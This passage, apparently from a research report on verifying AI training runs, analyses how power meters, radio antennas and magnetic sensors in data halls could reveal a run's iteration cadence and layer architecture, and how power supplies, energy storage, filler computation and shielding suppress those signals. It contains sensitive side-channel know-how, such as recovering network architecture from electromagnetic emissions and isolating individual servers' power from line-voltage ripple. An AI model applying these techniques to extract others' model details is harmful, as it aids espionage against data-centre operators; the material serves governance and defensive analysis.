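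Averaging over many iterations can make up for a moderate timing spread between replicas. With a spread of 5 milliseconds, 17% of the 60 Hz amplitude remains, and a day's averaging more than compensates for the loss. With a spread of 20 milliseconds, only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the amplitude remains, and restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take about 5 × 10²⁴ iterations.

Averaging over iterations does not recover the leftover 9% if the delays change at random, because the leftover then has a different phase in each iteration and averages away like noise. If the delays persist, for example because the same chips are always hot, the sum is the same in every iteration and averaging preserves it. Lin and colleagues found that the iterations of a slow job were usually slowed by similar amounts, which suggests that at least part of the delay pattern persists. Even then, the average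 would be a sum of 128 copies of the layer pattern, each shifted by its own unknown delay.

An observer who only wants the frequency of the layers can instead compute the power spectrum of each iteration separately and average the spectra. This discards the phase, so a weak line remains detectable even if its phase is random. The gain is smaller because the faintest detectable amplitude improves only with the fourth root of the number of iterations, or about 11-fold over a day. The averaged spectrum would show how often layer passes repeat, but not what happens within a pass or the order of the layers.

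The observer cannot line up the iterations by cutting the recording every 6.2 seconds, because their length varies. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 1% to 2% shift in speed over a day caused by temperature. That changes the length of an iteration by 60 to 120 milliseconds and moves a layer in the middle by 30 to 60 milliseconds, several times the duration of a forward pass. The observer would have to find the start and end of each iteration in the trace and stretch or compress each one to a common length.

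Any remaining alignment error has the same effect as a timing spread between replicas. If the two are independent, their squares add:

s_total² = s_replicas² + s_alignment²

To keep half of a 60 Hz rhythm in the average, the total must stay below about 3 milliseconds. The natural reference point is the jump in power when computation resumes after the gradient exchange, but a meter that takes ten readings a second has 100 milliseconds between them. Fitting a curve to several readings could locate the jump more precisely, provided the jump has a consistent shape.

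Both kinds of error are smallest just after this landmark, because the replicas have had little time to drift apart and a wrong estimate of the iteration's length has not yet shifted the layers far. Averaging is therefore most likely to recover individual layer passes in the first few hundred milliseconds of an iteration.

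## Electromagnetic measurements in a hall of many accelerators

Xiao and colleagues recovered most of a network's architecture with an antenna a metre from a desktop computer. The same antenna in the aisle of a data hall would receive signals from thousands of accelerators at once. There appear to be no published measurements of emissions from racks of accelerators, and even in recent experiments, researchers tend to place a probe close to one device. In *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026), for example, Wang, Li and colleagues placed a probe next to a single network card and distinguished eight kinds of network activity with an average F1 score of 81%. The figures for a data hall below are therefore calculated from experiments with one or two devices and from standard radio physics.

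The lack of published measurements is only weak evidence that a hall is safe. Governments have long studied electromagnetic leaks under the codename TEMPEST, and much of that work remains classified, according to a Congressional Research Service memo.

### Near fields and radiated fields

A power meter weights every accelerator behind it equally, but an antenna's reading depends on how far away each accelerator is, which way the antenna points and how much metal is in between.

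At distances well under a wavelength, the magnetic field from a small loop of current weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor therefore receives a field 8,000 times as strong from a loop 5 millimetres away as from an identical loop 10 centimetres away, so a near-field probe can isolate a single component. Further out, radiated waves dominate, and their power falls only with the square of the distance.

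For a GPU's gigahertz emissions, an antenna in the aisle receives mostly radiated waves. Horvath and colleagues estimate where the far field begins with the formula

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the size of the source and λ the wavelength. A chip 2.5 centimetres across and a wavelength of 12 centimetres give about 1 centimetre. They warn that the chip itself may not be what radiates. If the source were a whole card 30 centimetres long, the formula would give 1.5 metres.

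### Unrelated carriers, shared modulation

Each chip i in a hall emits its own carrier, whose amplitude Aᵢ(t) rises and falls with the chip's work. Even chips of the same model differ slightly in frequency, because no two oscillators are exactly alike. In *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues found that the memory clocks of two AMD graphics cards of the same model, at around 2,000 MHz, were 12.6 kHz apart.

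Two such carriers drift in and out of phase 12,600 times a second, so they alternately reinforce and cancel each other. Averaged over many of these cycles, their powers simply add:

P(t) = ½ Σᵢ Aᵢ(t)²

The carriers therefore add incoherently, but the slow changes in their strength can still line up. If all the accelerators read their memory at the same moments, every term in the sum rises and falls together, whatever the carrier phases. How well they line up depends on the timing spread between replicas, as it does for a power meter. The waves' travel time is negligible, at 67 nanoseconds for 20 metres.

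The unrelated carriers add some noise because their combined power fluctuates randomly around its average. If the emissions fill a band of width B and the observer averages over a time T, the relative error is about 1/√(B·T). ModelSpy's receiver covered 8 MHz and its software averaged over 0.1 milliseconds, for an error of 3.5%. Averaging over a 16-millisecond forward pass of one layer in the Llama 3 run would reduce the error to about 0.3%.

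An antenna may also show a different pattern from a power meter, because the radio emissions in these experiments follow memory traffic more closely than they follow total power. The optimizer update, which appears as a dip in power, might appear as a peak in the radio signal because the chip is busy moving data through memory, but this is conjecture.

It is also unclear how well results from consumer cards apply to data-centre accelerators. Zhan and colleagues mainly used a signal that appears and disappears as the card switches its memory clock between performance levels, and an accelerator under constant load might rarely switch. But when they fixed NVIDIA cards at the highest level, another carrier appeared, and its strength varied with memory traffic. On one card, they used this carrier to identify which of 50 websites a browser was displaying, with 89% accuracy, compared with 64% for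 the switching signal. The cards in these tests have separate memory chips on the board, whereas large data-centre accelerators keep most of their memory inside the chip package, so their emissions could be weaker or at other frequencies.

### One accelerator against the rest of the hall

Suppose an antenna stands in a hall with ten accelerators per square metre, the nearest 1 metre away and the furthest 20 metres away. Racks of 36 accelerators would give this density if each rack took up 3.6 square metres, including its share of the aisles. Suppose also that all the accelerators radiate equally in every direction and that nothing blocks the radiation.

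A ring of radius r and width dr contains ρ·2πr·dr accelerators, where ρ is the density. Each delivers 1/r² times as much power as one at 1 metre. Adding up all the rings gives

∫ ρ · 2πr · (1/r²) dr = 2πρ · ln 20 = 2π × 10 × 3.0 ≈ 190

The rest of the hall delivers about 190 times as much power as the nearest accelerator. The number of accelerators in a ring grows in proportion to the ring's radius, which partly offsets the loss of power with distance, so each doubling of the distance adds the same amount of power.

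In a real building, power usually falls somewhat faster. *In-Building Wideband Partition Loss Measurements at 2.5 GHz and 60 GHz* (2017) reports an exponent of 2.4 at 2.5 GHz, instead of the 2 that applies in free space. This reduces the 190 to about 110. The table compares how much each part of the hall contributes to a power meter and to the antenna:

| Distance from the antenna | Accelerators | Share of a meter's total | Share of the antenna's total, free space | Share of the antenna's total, exponent 2.4 |
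|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 m | 94 | 0.8% | 23% | 35% |
| 2 to 5 m | 660 | 5% | 31% | 33% |
| 5 to 10 m | 2,360 | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| 10 to 20 m | 9,420 | 75% | 23% | 14% |

If an attacker used ModelSpy on one accelerator in the hall, signals from the others would mask the target's. In free space, the antenna would have to be about 7 centimetres from the target to receive as much power from it as from all the accelerators more than 1 metre away. At that distance, ModelSpy would have little advantage over a near-field probe.

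The comparison is more favourable to the observer in a synchronized training run, because the other accelerators are doing related work. The nearest 128 accelerators, the size of one replica in the Llama 3 run, would be between 1 and about 2.3 metres away and deliver 27% of the power in free space. If they formed one replica, its layer rhythm would make up about a quarter of the antenna's signal, before any loss from the staggered pipeline stages, whereas each of the 128 replicas contributes less than 1% of the power reading for the whole run. An antenna might therefore reveal layers that the facility meter averages away, provided the operator places each replica's accelerators together.

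Reflections from metal would weaken this advantage. Factories may be a reasonable stand-in for data halls, and *Mid-band Propagation Measurements in Industrial Environments* (2025) found places in industrial buildings where more power arrived by scattering than along the direct path. If waves bounce around a hall many times before they fade, distant accelerators contribute nearly as much as close ones, and the antenna's total becomes more like a facility meter's. The echoes would hardly blur the layers in time, because the measured delays were spread over only 6.5 to 41.5 nanoseconds, while ModelSpy's analysis used one value every 100,000 nanoseconds.

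### Separating the signals

Zhan and colleagues ran the only electromagnetic test we found with more than one GPU, and it was small. They placed two computers with identical graphics cards less than a metre apart. One displayed a blinking cursor and the other played a video. A well-positioned directional antenna 3 metres away could pick up the first card alone. When it picked up both, they could still separate the signals because the cards' clock frequencies differed by 12.6 kHz.

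In a data hall, the frequency method would have too few distinguishable frequencies to separate all the accelerators. Deliberately varying each memory clock splits its signal into more than a hundred lines spaced 30 to 33 kHz apart. Zhan and colleagues added these lines together to strengthen the signal, using recordings cut into 10-millisecond pieces. Pieces of that length can distinguish frequencies 100 Hz apart, which gives only about 300 positions between neighboring lines. With 12,500 accelerators in the hall, about 40 would share each position. Longer pieces would separate more accelerators but blur changes over time. Pieces of 1 millisecond, short enough to follow events within a layer, would give only about 30 positions, each shared by about 400 accelerators.

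An array of antennas, like the one Xiao and colleagues propose, can separate signals by direction instead. The observer delays each antenna's signal so that waves from the chosen direction line up and add, while waves from elsewhere mostly cancel. An array of width L can distinguish directions about λ/L radians apart. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so separating racks 60 centimetres wide from 5 metres away requires an array about half a metre wide. Separating accelerators 10 centimetres apart from the same distance requires an array 3 metres wide, or roughly 100 antennas in a row at the usual spacing of half a wavelength.

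An antenna array cannot isolate a rack by direction alone, because other racks stand behind it. Reflections also bring in some of the target's signal from other directions, and some of the other racks' signals from the target's direction. More elaborate processing can use the reflections, since each accelerator's waves reach the antennas in a slightly different pattern, but K antennas can completely cancel at most K − 1 interfering sources. Isolating a rack or a small group of accelerators might therefore be more realistic than isolating a single one. That could be enough to study layers if the accelerators in the group work in sync.

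### Metal, coolant and shielding

A metal rack weakens the radio signal, but its openings matter more than the thickness of the metal. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the absorption of mild steel as about 9 decibels for every 7 micrometres at 800 MHz, where 10 decibels means a tenfold loss of power. A sheet 1 millimetre thick would absorb more than 1,000 decibels, so practically all the signal that escapes must go through vents, seams and cable holes. Even so, Zhan and colleagues could detect graphics cards in an all-metal desktop computer case from 3 metres or more away in many directions.

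Purpose-built enclosures block signals far better. According to MIRI, tests of some enclosures designed to a US National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106, indicate a loss of 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. In free space, an antenna would have to move from 1 metre to 100 kilometres from the source for the signal to weaken that much. But AI racks need strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical fibres, which all require openings in the enclosure. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with cables, coolant and air passing through ducts that have at least two right-angled bends.

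In liquid-cooled systems, the metal plates that carry coolant keep a near-field probe from reaching the chips and probably block some of the radiation. However, MIRI warns that the pipes and the coolant itself can conduct electrical signals out of an enclosure, and recommends grounding both. Its estimates are for a device that transmits on purpose, so they do not show how much of an accelerator's ordinary activity would leak this way.

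Shielding can also help an observer inside it. MIRI's design includes an antenna in each enclosure to detect forbidden transmissions. The metal walls would block most of the interference from the rest of the hall, so the antenna would mainly pick up signals from the enclosure's own eight racks, which hold 576 accelerators. MIRI would also put a jammer inside, but the inspectors would know the jamming signal and could subtract it from their recordings, so the jammer would hide the operator's architecture much better from outsiders than from the inspectors.

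Few commercial data centres are likely to have such protection today. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified environments. That may change for the most valuable models. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect AI systems from the most capable states, calls for radio shielding of the building and NSA 94-106 enclosures for the racks that run protected models.

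Even these enclosures are not designed to stop slow magnetic fields. An accelerator's supply current varies mostly below 20 kHz, where the wavelength exceeds 15 kilometres, so the whole hall lies in the near field. There is no carrier, and the fields themselves add. If they all pointed the same way and varied in step, more than half of the combined field in the example hall would come from accelerators within 2 metres of the sensor. MIRI cites an experiment in which magnetic fields passed through a centimetre of copper about equally well at all frequencies up to 200 Hz and had disappeared by 100 kHz. The estimated layer rhythms of the Llama 3 run, at about 30 and 60 Hz, are in the range that gets through. A magnetic sensor would have to detect them among the fields of the building's mains wiring, which are probably much stronger and, in North America, also alternate at 60 Hz.

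## What power supplies, smoothing equipment and meters remove

Capacitors and batteries between an accelerator and a rack or facility meter charge when the load is low and discharge when it is high, so measurements taken upstream miss some fluctuations.

Slow fluctuations are harder to hide because they involve more energy. Suppose an accelerator's power swings by ΔP above and below its average in a sine wave of frequency f. To hide the swing completely, a store must take in and give back

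E = ΔP / (πf)

in every cycle. For a swing of 300 watts either way, that is 1.6 joules at 60 Hz, the estimated rhythm of forward passes through a layer in the Llama 3 run. At 0.16 Hz, the run's estimated iteration cadence, it is about 600 joules. Small capacitors can therefore hide the layers, whereas hiding the iterations takes batteries or very large banks of capacitors.

### From the chip to the rack's power supply

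The capacitors in the voltage regulators next to the chip are the first energy stores to smooth its power draw. According to *EasyRider*, regulation circuits smooth out processor events shorter than a millisecond. Kimpson's recordings were made at an H200's supply cables, after this smoothing, which may be one reason why so little of their variation lay above 20 kHz. A layer's forward pass in the Llama 3 run took about 16 milliseconds, which is too long for the regulators to smooth out.

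The rack's power supply removes more. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) describes the usual server design. One converter turns alternating current into direct current at about 380 volts, a large capacitor holds that voltage steady, and a second converter lowers it to the server's 12 volts. International rules require the first converter to include a power-factor correction circuit, which makes the supply draw current with the same smooth sine shape as the mains voltage.

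This circuit has two control loops. A fast inner loop keeps the current in the shape of a sine wave. A slow outer loop measures the capacitor's voltage and makes the sine wave taller or shorter until the incoming power matches the load.

The outer loop has to be slow because a single-phase supply delivers its power in pulses at twice the mains frequency. In North America, this makes the capacitor's voltage ripple at 120 Hz even under a constant load. If the outer loop corrected this ripple, it would distort the current. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2012) therefore specifies in a data sheet that the loop's bandwidth, the highest frequency it can follow, must be considerably lower than the ripple frequency. Its later design guide (2020) gives a bandwidth of about 10 Hz, while onsemi, another chipmaker, gives about 20 Hz as the usual choice.

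Until the outer loop reacts, the capacitor covers the difference between the load and the incoming power. If the loop behaves like a simple low-pass filter with bandwidth f_c, the fraction of a load fluctuation that reaches the mains is

1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

For the estimated rhythms of the Llama 3 run, this gives:

| Rhythm | Reaches the mains, 10 Hz loop | Reaches the mains, 20 Hz loop |
|---|---|---|
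| Iteration, 0.16 Hz | 100% | 100% |
| Moving on to the next layer, 3.8 Hz | 93% | 98% |
| Backward pass of a layer, 30 Hz | 32% | 55% |
| Forward pass of a layer, 60 Hz | 16% | 32% |
| Exchanges within a layer, 240 Hz | 4% | 8% |

Real supplies can let more through. The Texas Instruments design switches to a faster response when a large load step pushes the capacitor's voltage out of its normal range. In a balanced three-phase supply, the three phases' pulses add up to constant power, so designers have less reason to make the control loop slow.

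The calculation roughly fits what engineers intend. Data-centre GPUs can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and Choukse and colleagues report that these peaks should usually not be visible beyond the rack's power supplies, though this depends on the system's design. A supply that hides a 50-millisecond peak should also hide most of a 16-millisecond peak of the same height.

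Bizo (2025) seems to contradict this in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, a note from the data-centre advisers Uptime Institute. He warns that a few dozen racks can change their alternating-current power by several hundred kilowatts or more within milliseconds. The two accounts may still be roughly consistent, because a 10 Hz loop passes on about two-thirds of a sudden step within 16 milliseconds. The loop therefore passes on a large step that lasts for a second but removes most of a small ripple that reverses every few milliseconds.

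### Backup supplies and transformers

At many sites, power also passes through an uninterruptible power supply that converts it to direct current and back. Its rectifier has a control loop too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in Virginia that lasted nearly two hours. Investigators traced it to a single data-centre campus, and its frequency was consistent with the voltage loop of an uninterruptible supply or a rectifier. A line in a site's power spectrum therefore doesn't necessarily come from the computing.

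If the uninterruptible supply also has a 10 Hz loop, the two stages together pass 16% of 16%, or 2.7%, of a 60 Hz rhythm. Larger units have more capacitance and absorb more, according to Bizo. A transformer has to pass the mains frequency and hardly affects such slow changes in load, but it blocks ripple at tens of thousands of cycles per second.

A filter weakens a rhythm without erasing it, and it weakens any noise from the chip by the same factor. An observer can no longer detect the rhythm when it falls below the noise that cooling, other jobs and the meter add after the filter.

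*EasyRider* assumes about 700 watts per GPU, which gives 11.5 megawatts for the 16,384 GPUs in the Llama 3 run. If each accelerator's power rippled by 10% at the layer frequency, and 4% of that ripple remained after summing across staggered pipeline stages and unsynchronised replicas, the site's ripple would be about 46 kilowatts. Two 10 Hz smoothing stages would reduce it to about 1.2 kilowatts. The power swing from one iteration to the next would pass through both almost unchanged.

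The converters also distort the meter's reading of the chip's power, because their efficiency depends on the load. Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, calculated the effect from measured efficiency curves. With a load that alternated between 5 kilowatts and 510 watts once a second, the rack's converters were 95.97% efficient, compared with 96.82% at the same average load held constant. Including the final step down to the chip's voltage, efficiency was 89.45% with the alternating load and 90.96% with the constant one. The difference is too small to hide a rhythm in the chip's power, but an inspector who estimates computation from energy would be off by one or two per cent.

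### Load changes near the mains frequency

The estimated 60 Hz rhythm of forward passes happens to coincide with the mains frequency in North America, which makes it especially awkward to measure. When the load varies at a frequency f_m, the height of the mains current varies with it:

i(t) = [1 + m·cos(2πf_m t)] · cos(2πf₀t)

Here f₀ is the mains frequency and m the relative size of the variation. Multiplying this out gives the original mains wave and two weaker waves, one at f₀ − f_m and one at f₀ + f_m. On 60 Hz mains, a 30 Hz rhythm in the load appears in the current at 30 and 90 Hz. A 60 Hz rhythm appears at 120 Hz and at zero, which is direct current. Transformers do not pass direct current, and many common current sensors cannot measure it, so half of the signal is lost.

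Power meters also remove some of the fast variation in a load's power. Single-phase power pulses at 120 Hz whatever the load does, so meters average over whole mains cycles to get a steady reading. Averaging over one cycle, a sixtieth of a second, removes a 60 Hz rhythm in the load because its peak and dip cancel. A 30 Hz rhythm keeps 64% of its amplitude.

An instrument that records the voltage and current waveforms of all three phases can avoid this averaging, because the power pulses cancel when the phases are added. But a small constant error in one current sensor, multiplied by the 60 Hz voltage, produces a false 60 Hz line in the calculated power, and the observer would have to distinguish it from the real one.

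The coincidence is specific to this run. If the layers repeat at 70 Hz, which is within the uncertainty of the estimate, their signal in the current lies at 10 and 130 Hz and is easier to separate. In countries with 50 Hz mains, the problem arises when the layers repeat at 50 Hz. Cables that carry direct current, such as those inside the rack, do not have this problem.

### What researchers have read through power supplies

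Some information about the work still gets through the power supply. Clark, Mustafa and colleagues (2013), in *Current Events*, modified a wall outlet to measure a computer's current 250,000 times a second as the computer loaded web pages. A classifier identified which of 51 pages had loaded with 99% precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and 99% recall (the share of page loads it caught). When tested on 441 pages it had never seen, it mistook them for one of the known pages only 1.6% of the time. At an effective rate of 7,800 readings a second, precision and recall were still about 90%.

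This is compatible with a slow control loop. Loading a page takes seconds, and the classifier used only the total strength of each frequency band over the whole trace, so it did not need to resolve events lasting a few milliseconds. It also chose from a closed set, as in the slower of the GPU experiments. When Clark and colleagues trained it on one computer and tested it on another with a different operating system, precision and recall never exceeded 10%. Training it on both computers raised them to about 98%.

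Clark's team measured one computer at its own outlet, while Islam and Ren measured other people's servers from a neighbouring outlet. They studied shared data centres, where a malicious customer might want to know when the others are drawing a lot of power in order to overload the supply at that moment. The drop in line voltage as the load rises was a poor guide to this, because it was only a few millivolts, whereas the output of the uninterruptible supply drifted by as much as 5 volts.

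Islam and Ren found a better signal in the power-factor correction circuits, which switch on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second. The switching leaves a ripple on the line voltage at frequencies far above the mains frequency, and the ripple grows with the server's power. They connected 13 servers to one rack distribution unit, sampled its voltage 200,000 times a second and computed the ripple's strength for each second. Over 12 hours, the ripple's strength tracked the power of three groups of servers, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. They could tell the groups apart because each used a different type of power supply, with its own switching frequency.

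The method turns 200,000 readings into one power value per second for each group. That is fast enough to follow a six-second iteration but far too slow to follow individual layers. Analysing shorter stretches of readings would probably not help much, because the ripple's strength depends on the mains current, which the supply's slow outer loop controls.

Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, used the same ripple to tell individual servers apart. Even power supplies from the same batch switch at frequencies a few tens of hertz apart because their components are never identical. The team estimated the power of each of ten servers over five days using a single voltage sensor, with an average error of less than about 7%. An observer can therefore partly recover the power use of individual servers, which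 a shared meter would conceal by reporting only the total.

Transformers in the distribution units block the ripple, so the technique needs a separate sensor for every unit, and larger units need one for each phase. Servers that share a power supply appear as one, and NVIDIA's GB200 racks feed all their servers from shared power shelves. The technique does not work in data centres that distribute direct current, which *EasyRider* predicts future AI sites will do at 400 or 800 volts.

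In all three studies, the sensor was on the same local circuit as the computers. The two that used the ripple needed more than 100,000 readings a second, and even the reduced rate in the outlet study was 7,800 a second, far more than a meter that takes ten. None of the studies tried to recover a neural network's architecture.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Operators of large training sites also remove fluctuations on purpose. Power swings can set off resonances in generators and transmission lines, so utilities may limit how quickly a site's load changes and how strongly it oscillates at critical frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of a critical range, which includes the rate of training iterations in the Llama 3 run.

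One remedy is filler computation, in which a second program keeps the GPU busy whenever the training job pauses. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which runs matrix multiplications as soon as GPU activity drops. Firefly could raise power to the GPU's full rating and slowed the training job by less than 5%, but it needed many processor cores to check the GPU's activity every millisecond.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method, which the cloud provider has adopted. A program repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and measures how long the task takes to finish. The task takes longer when the GPU is busy with training than when it is idle, and the program uses this difference to start or stop the filler within about 5 milliseconds.

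Filler changes the power the chip itself draws, so even a probe on the board records the smoothed load. The filler may still leave traces, because power dips for about 5 milliseconds at the start of each pause before the filler begins. A reading averaged over 100 milliseconds would show the dip at about a twentieth of its depth. A fast probe might use these dips to find the boundaries between computation and communication, though this is conjecture. The exchanges within a Llama 3 layer last about half a millisecond or slightly more, which is too short for the filler to cover.

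### Power floors

NVIDIA's GB200 implements the same idea in hardware. The operator can limit how quickly each GPU's power rises or falls, and can set a minimum power level during a job. When the training job uses less than that minimum, the GPU burns extra power to make up the difference. If the job stops, the GPU stays at the minimum for a set time and then ramps down.

Choukse and colleagues used a power trace from a real training job to simulate a minimum power draw of 90% of the GPU's rated power. This floor increased the GPUs' total energy use by 10.5%. An inspector who estimated the number of operations from this energy without allowing for the floor would overestimate the amount of training.

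Even this setting leaves a considerable swing in power. The floor cannot be higher than 90% of rated power, and the limit on short peaks cannot be lower than 110%, so each GPU can still vary by at least 20% of its rating. A 100-megawatt job therefore could not meet a utility's 10-megawatt limit on swings. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power drops by 80% during communication. If a GB200 would otherwise swing by a similar amount, the floor would reduce the iteration signal to about a quarter of its original size, which an observer could still detect easily in a large run.

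The floor's effect on the layer pattern depends on how deep the layers' dips are. It cuts off anything below 90%, including deep pauses between operations, but leaves ripple above that level unchanged. A floor could therefore greatly weaken the iteration cadence while leaving much of the layer pattern intact, the opposite of what a power supply does.

It is unclear how much operators will use the feature, because it wears out. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle expects it to last one to two years, depending on use, and does not consider it a practical long-term solution.

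### Energy storage in the rack

Energy storage smooths the load without deliberately wasting energy. The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU and take up about half the supplies' volume, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. The company compared old and new supplies while training a language model. With the old ones, the power drawn from the grid fluctuated much like the rack's own consumption. The new ones largely removed the rapid variations and lowered peak demand by 30%.

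The capacitors can smooth only short events. By the energy formula, 65 joules could completely hide a swing of 300 watts either way at frequencies of about 1.5 Hz or higher. At 0.16 Hz, they hold only about a tenth of the energy needed. *EasyRider* gives a limit of about 60 milliseconds for these supplies, which is consistent with 65 joules replacing about 1,080 watts for that long. Such capacitors could easily hide the layer passes of the Llama 3 run, but most of the iteration swing would remain unless the operator added a floor or filler.

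Other manufacturers are taking similar steps. The chipmaker Infineon has published a design for a 12-kilowatt power supply for AI hardware, with an energy buffer that limits how fast the current from the grid can change.

Batteries can deal with the slower swings. In the EasyRider prototype, built at Stanford University, capacitors and inductors filter changes of up to about 50 milliseconds and a battery handles the rest. The battery's current i_B responds to the rack's current i_R according to

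di_B/dt + β·i_B + di_R/dt = 0

where β is the fastest change that the grid allows, as a fraction of the rack's maximum power per second. The grid supplies i_R + i_B. For a rhythm of frequency f, solving the equation shows that the fraction left in the grid's current is

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, gives an example with a limit of 2 megawatts per second for a 40-megawatt cluster, which makes β 0.05 per second. About 5% of a 0.16 Hz rhythm would then remain, 0.2% of a 3.8 Hz rhythm and 0.01% of a 60 Hz rhythm, before the filter's capacitors and inductors remove more. Above their cutoff frequency, the capacitors and inductors can weaken fluctuations by a further factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in frequency.

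Of the measures described here, this would protect an architecture most effectively, but it is still a prototype. It handles up to 10 kilowatts, and its parts cost $3,500. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks draw 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues, so each would need around 20 such units. By 2026, operators could already use filler, power floors and supplies with built-in capacitors.

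### On which side of the storage the sensor sits

Energy storage hides fluctuations only from meters upstream of it. NVIDIA designed the direct-current cables inside its racks to carry the full fluctuations, and the EasyRider battery leaves the rack's own load unchanged. A sensor between the storage and the servers therefore records the unsmoothed load, and it measures direct current, which avoids the complications of the mains. A battery at the edge of the site hides even less, because every rack meter is between it and the chips.

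An observer who can also measure the storage could undo its effect. The rack's load is the grid power plus the battery's output, so adding the two records recovers the original trace. If an agreement allows a facility meter and also lets inspectors read the batteries' logs, they might learn more than its drafters intended.

If a rack has capacitors in its power supplies and the site has a battery further upstream, the parties could also agree to put the meter between the two. There it would record the slow power swings of the iterations, but the capacitors would have removed most of the faster variation from individual layers. This is close to what an inspector needs and an operator can accept. A meter upstream of the battery might miss the iterations as well. Operators have good reasons to smooth their power, so a flat reading there would not be evidence of cheating.

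### Sampling and averaging

The meter is the last filter. If it takes instantaneous readings at a fixed rate, rhythms faster than half that rate appear at a false, lower frequency (aliasing). At ten readings a second, a 61 Hz rhythm completes 6.1 cycles between readings, so it produces the same pattern of readings as a 1 Hz rhythm.

Aliasing makes a fast rhythm look slower but does not remove it. An observer who finds a 1 Hz line in such data cannot tell whether the true frequency is 1, 9, 11, 59 or 61 Hz. Changing the sampling rate would help tell them apart. At 11 readings a second, a true 1 Hz line would stay at 1 Hz, but a 61 Hz rhythm would appear at 5 Hz.

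Most power meters average over a window of time, which does remove fast rhythms. If the window lasts T seconds, the fraction of a rhythm's amplitude that remains is

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

With a one-second window, a 1 Hz rhythm disappears completely, because every window contains one full cycle and the peak cancels the dip. The same is true at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and every other whole number. Between these frequencies a little survives, such as 22% at 1.4 Hz, and with one reading per second it appears at a false frequency of 0.4 Hz. For the rhythms of the Llama 3 run, the formula gives:

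| Averaging window | Iteration, 0.16 Hz | Next layer, 3.8 Hz | Backward pass, about 30 Hz | Forward pass, about 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mains cycle (1/60 s) | 100% | 99% | 64% | Almost none |
| 0.1 s | 100% | 78% | At most 11% | At most 5% |
| 1 s | 96% | 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.5% |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.2% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The upper limits apply because the exact fraction depends on how many cycles fit into the window, and the layer frequencies are only estimates.

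The one-second window suits this run because its iterations are slow. The same meter would average out the power swings of a smaller job with one iteration per second. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities often compare planned and actual consumption over 5 to 15 minutes. Averages that long show how much energy a run uses but almost nothing about its iterations.

An inspector could therefore limit what a meter reveals by fixing its averaging window, as long as the meter averages its readings before storing or transmitting them. A meter that samples quickly and averages later in software still holds the detailed trace, and changing its settings would be enough to release it.

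## Power records from operating data centres

Companies that train large models rarely publish power data from their sites because they consider it commercially sensitive. In the few records available, the power swings of training remain visible even after the power draw of thousands of accelerators is added together and smoothed between the chips and the grid. No published record shows a network's layers, though most of the instruments sampled too slowly to detect them.

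### A large training job measured at its racks

Choukse and colleagues recorded the best-known trace, from a large production job on racks of DGX-H100 servers, each with eight H100 accelerators. The power repeatedly drops from near the accelerators' rated maximum to near idle, and most of the variation is at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

Frequencies at the upper end of this range can be harmonics, so they do not mean that iterations repeated three times a second. A regular cycle that is not a sine wave produces harmonics, which are additional lines at multiples of its basic frequency. If an iteration takes five seconds, for example, the first line is at 0.2 Hz and the harmonics are at 0.4 Hz, 0.6 Hz and so on. Sudden drops and rises in power strengthen the higher harmonics.

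Choukse and colleagues do not state how many accelerators the trace covers, what network the job trained or how often the meter took readings. Capturing a 3 Hz signal takes more than six readings a second, and capturing the layers of the Llama 3 run would take more than 60.

The trace gives power only in relative units, so it shows the shape of the swings but not their size. According to the paper, a data centre's power can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases, but this figure comes from a case study by the server maker Supermicro about xAI's cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

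*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) compares values read off the published graph with other measurements. The trace lasts only 152 seconds, and 30% of its variance falls between 0.2 and 1 Hz. In six traces of single servers fine-tuning a model, this band held less than 4%. The difference may arise because the racks were part of a job that synchronised many servers, while the accelerators in the single servers had to wait only for others in the same server. The jobs also differed in other ways.

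### Swings across whole clusters

Google has seen the same effect in clusters of its TPUs. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports swings of tens of megawatts during large synchronised training jobs, which can occupy a whole cluster. The power could change almost instantly, and the swings could repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. Gan and Ranganathan attribute the swings during normal running mostly to the alternation between computing and communicating within each training step.

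Another chart from Google compares AI data centres with ordinary cloud data centres, whose many small jobs are not synchronised. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that power in this chart fluctuates by about 1.5 megawatts at a cloud data centre and about 15 megawatts at an AI data centre.

Gan and Ranganathan mention tens of thousands of chips but give neither an exact number nor a sampling rate. Their account shows that power swings occur at cluster level and roughly how often they repeat, but it includes no spectrum that could reveal finer detail. In one test, smoothing software cut the swings by nearly half, which would still leave a strong signal at the iteration frequency.

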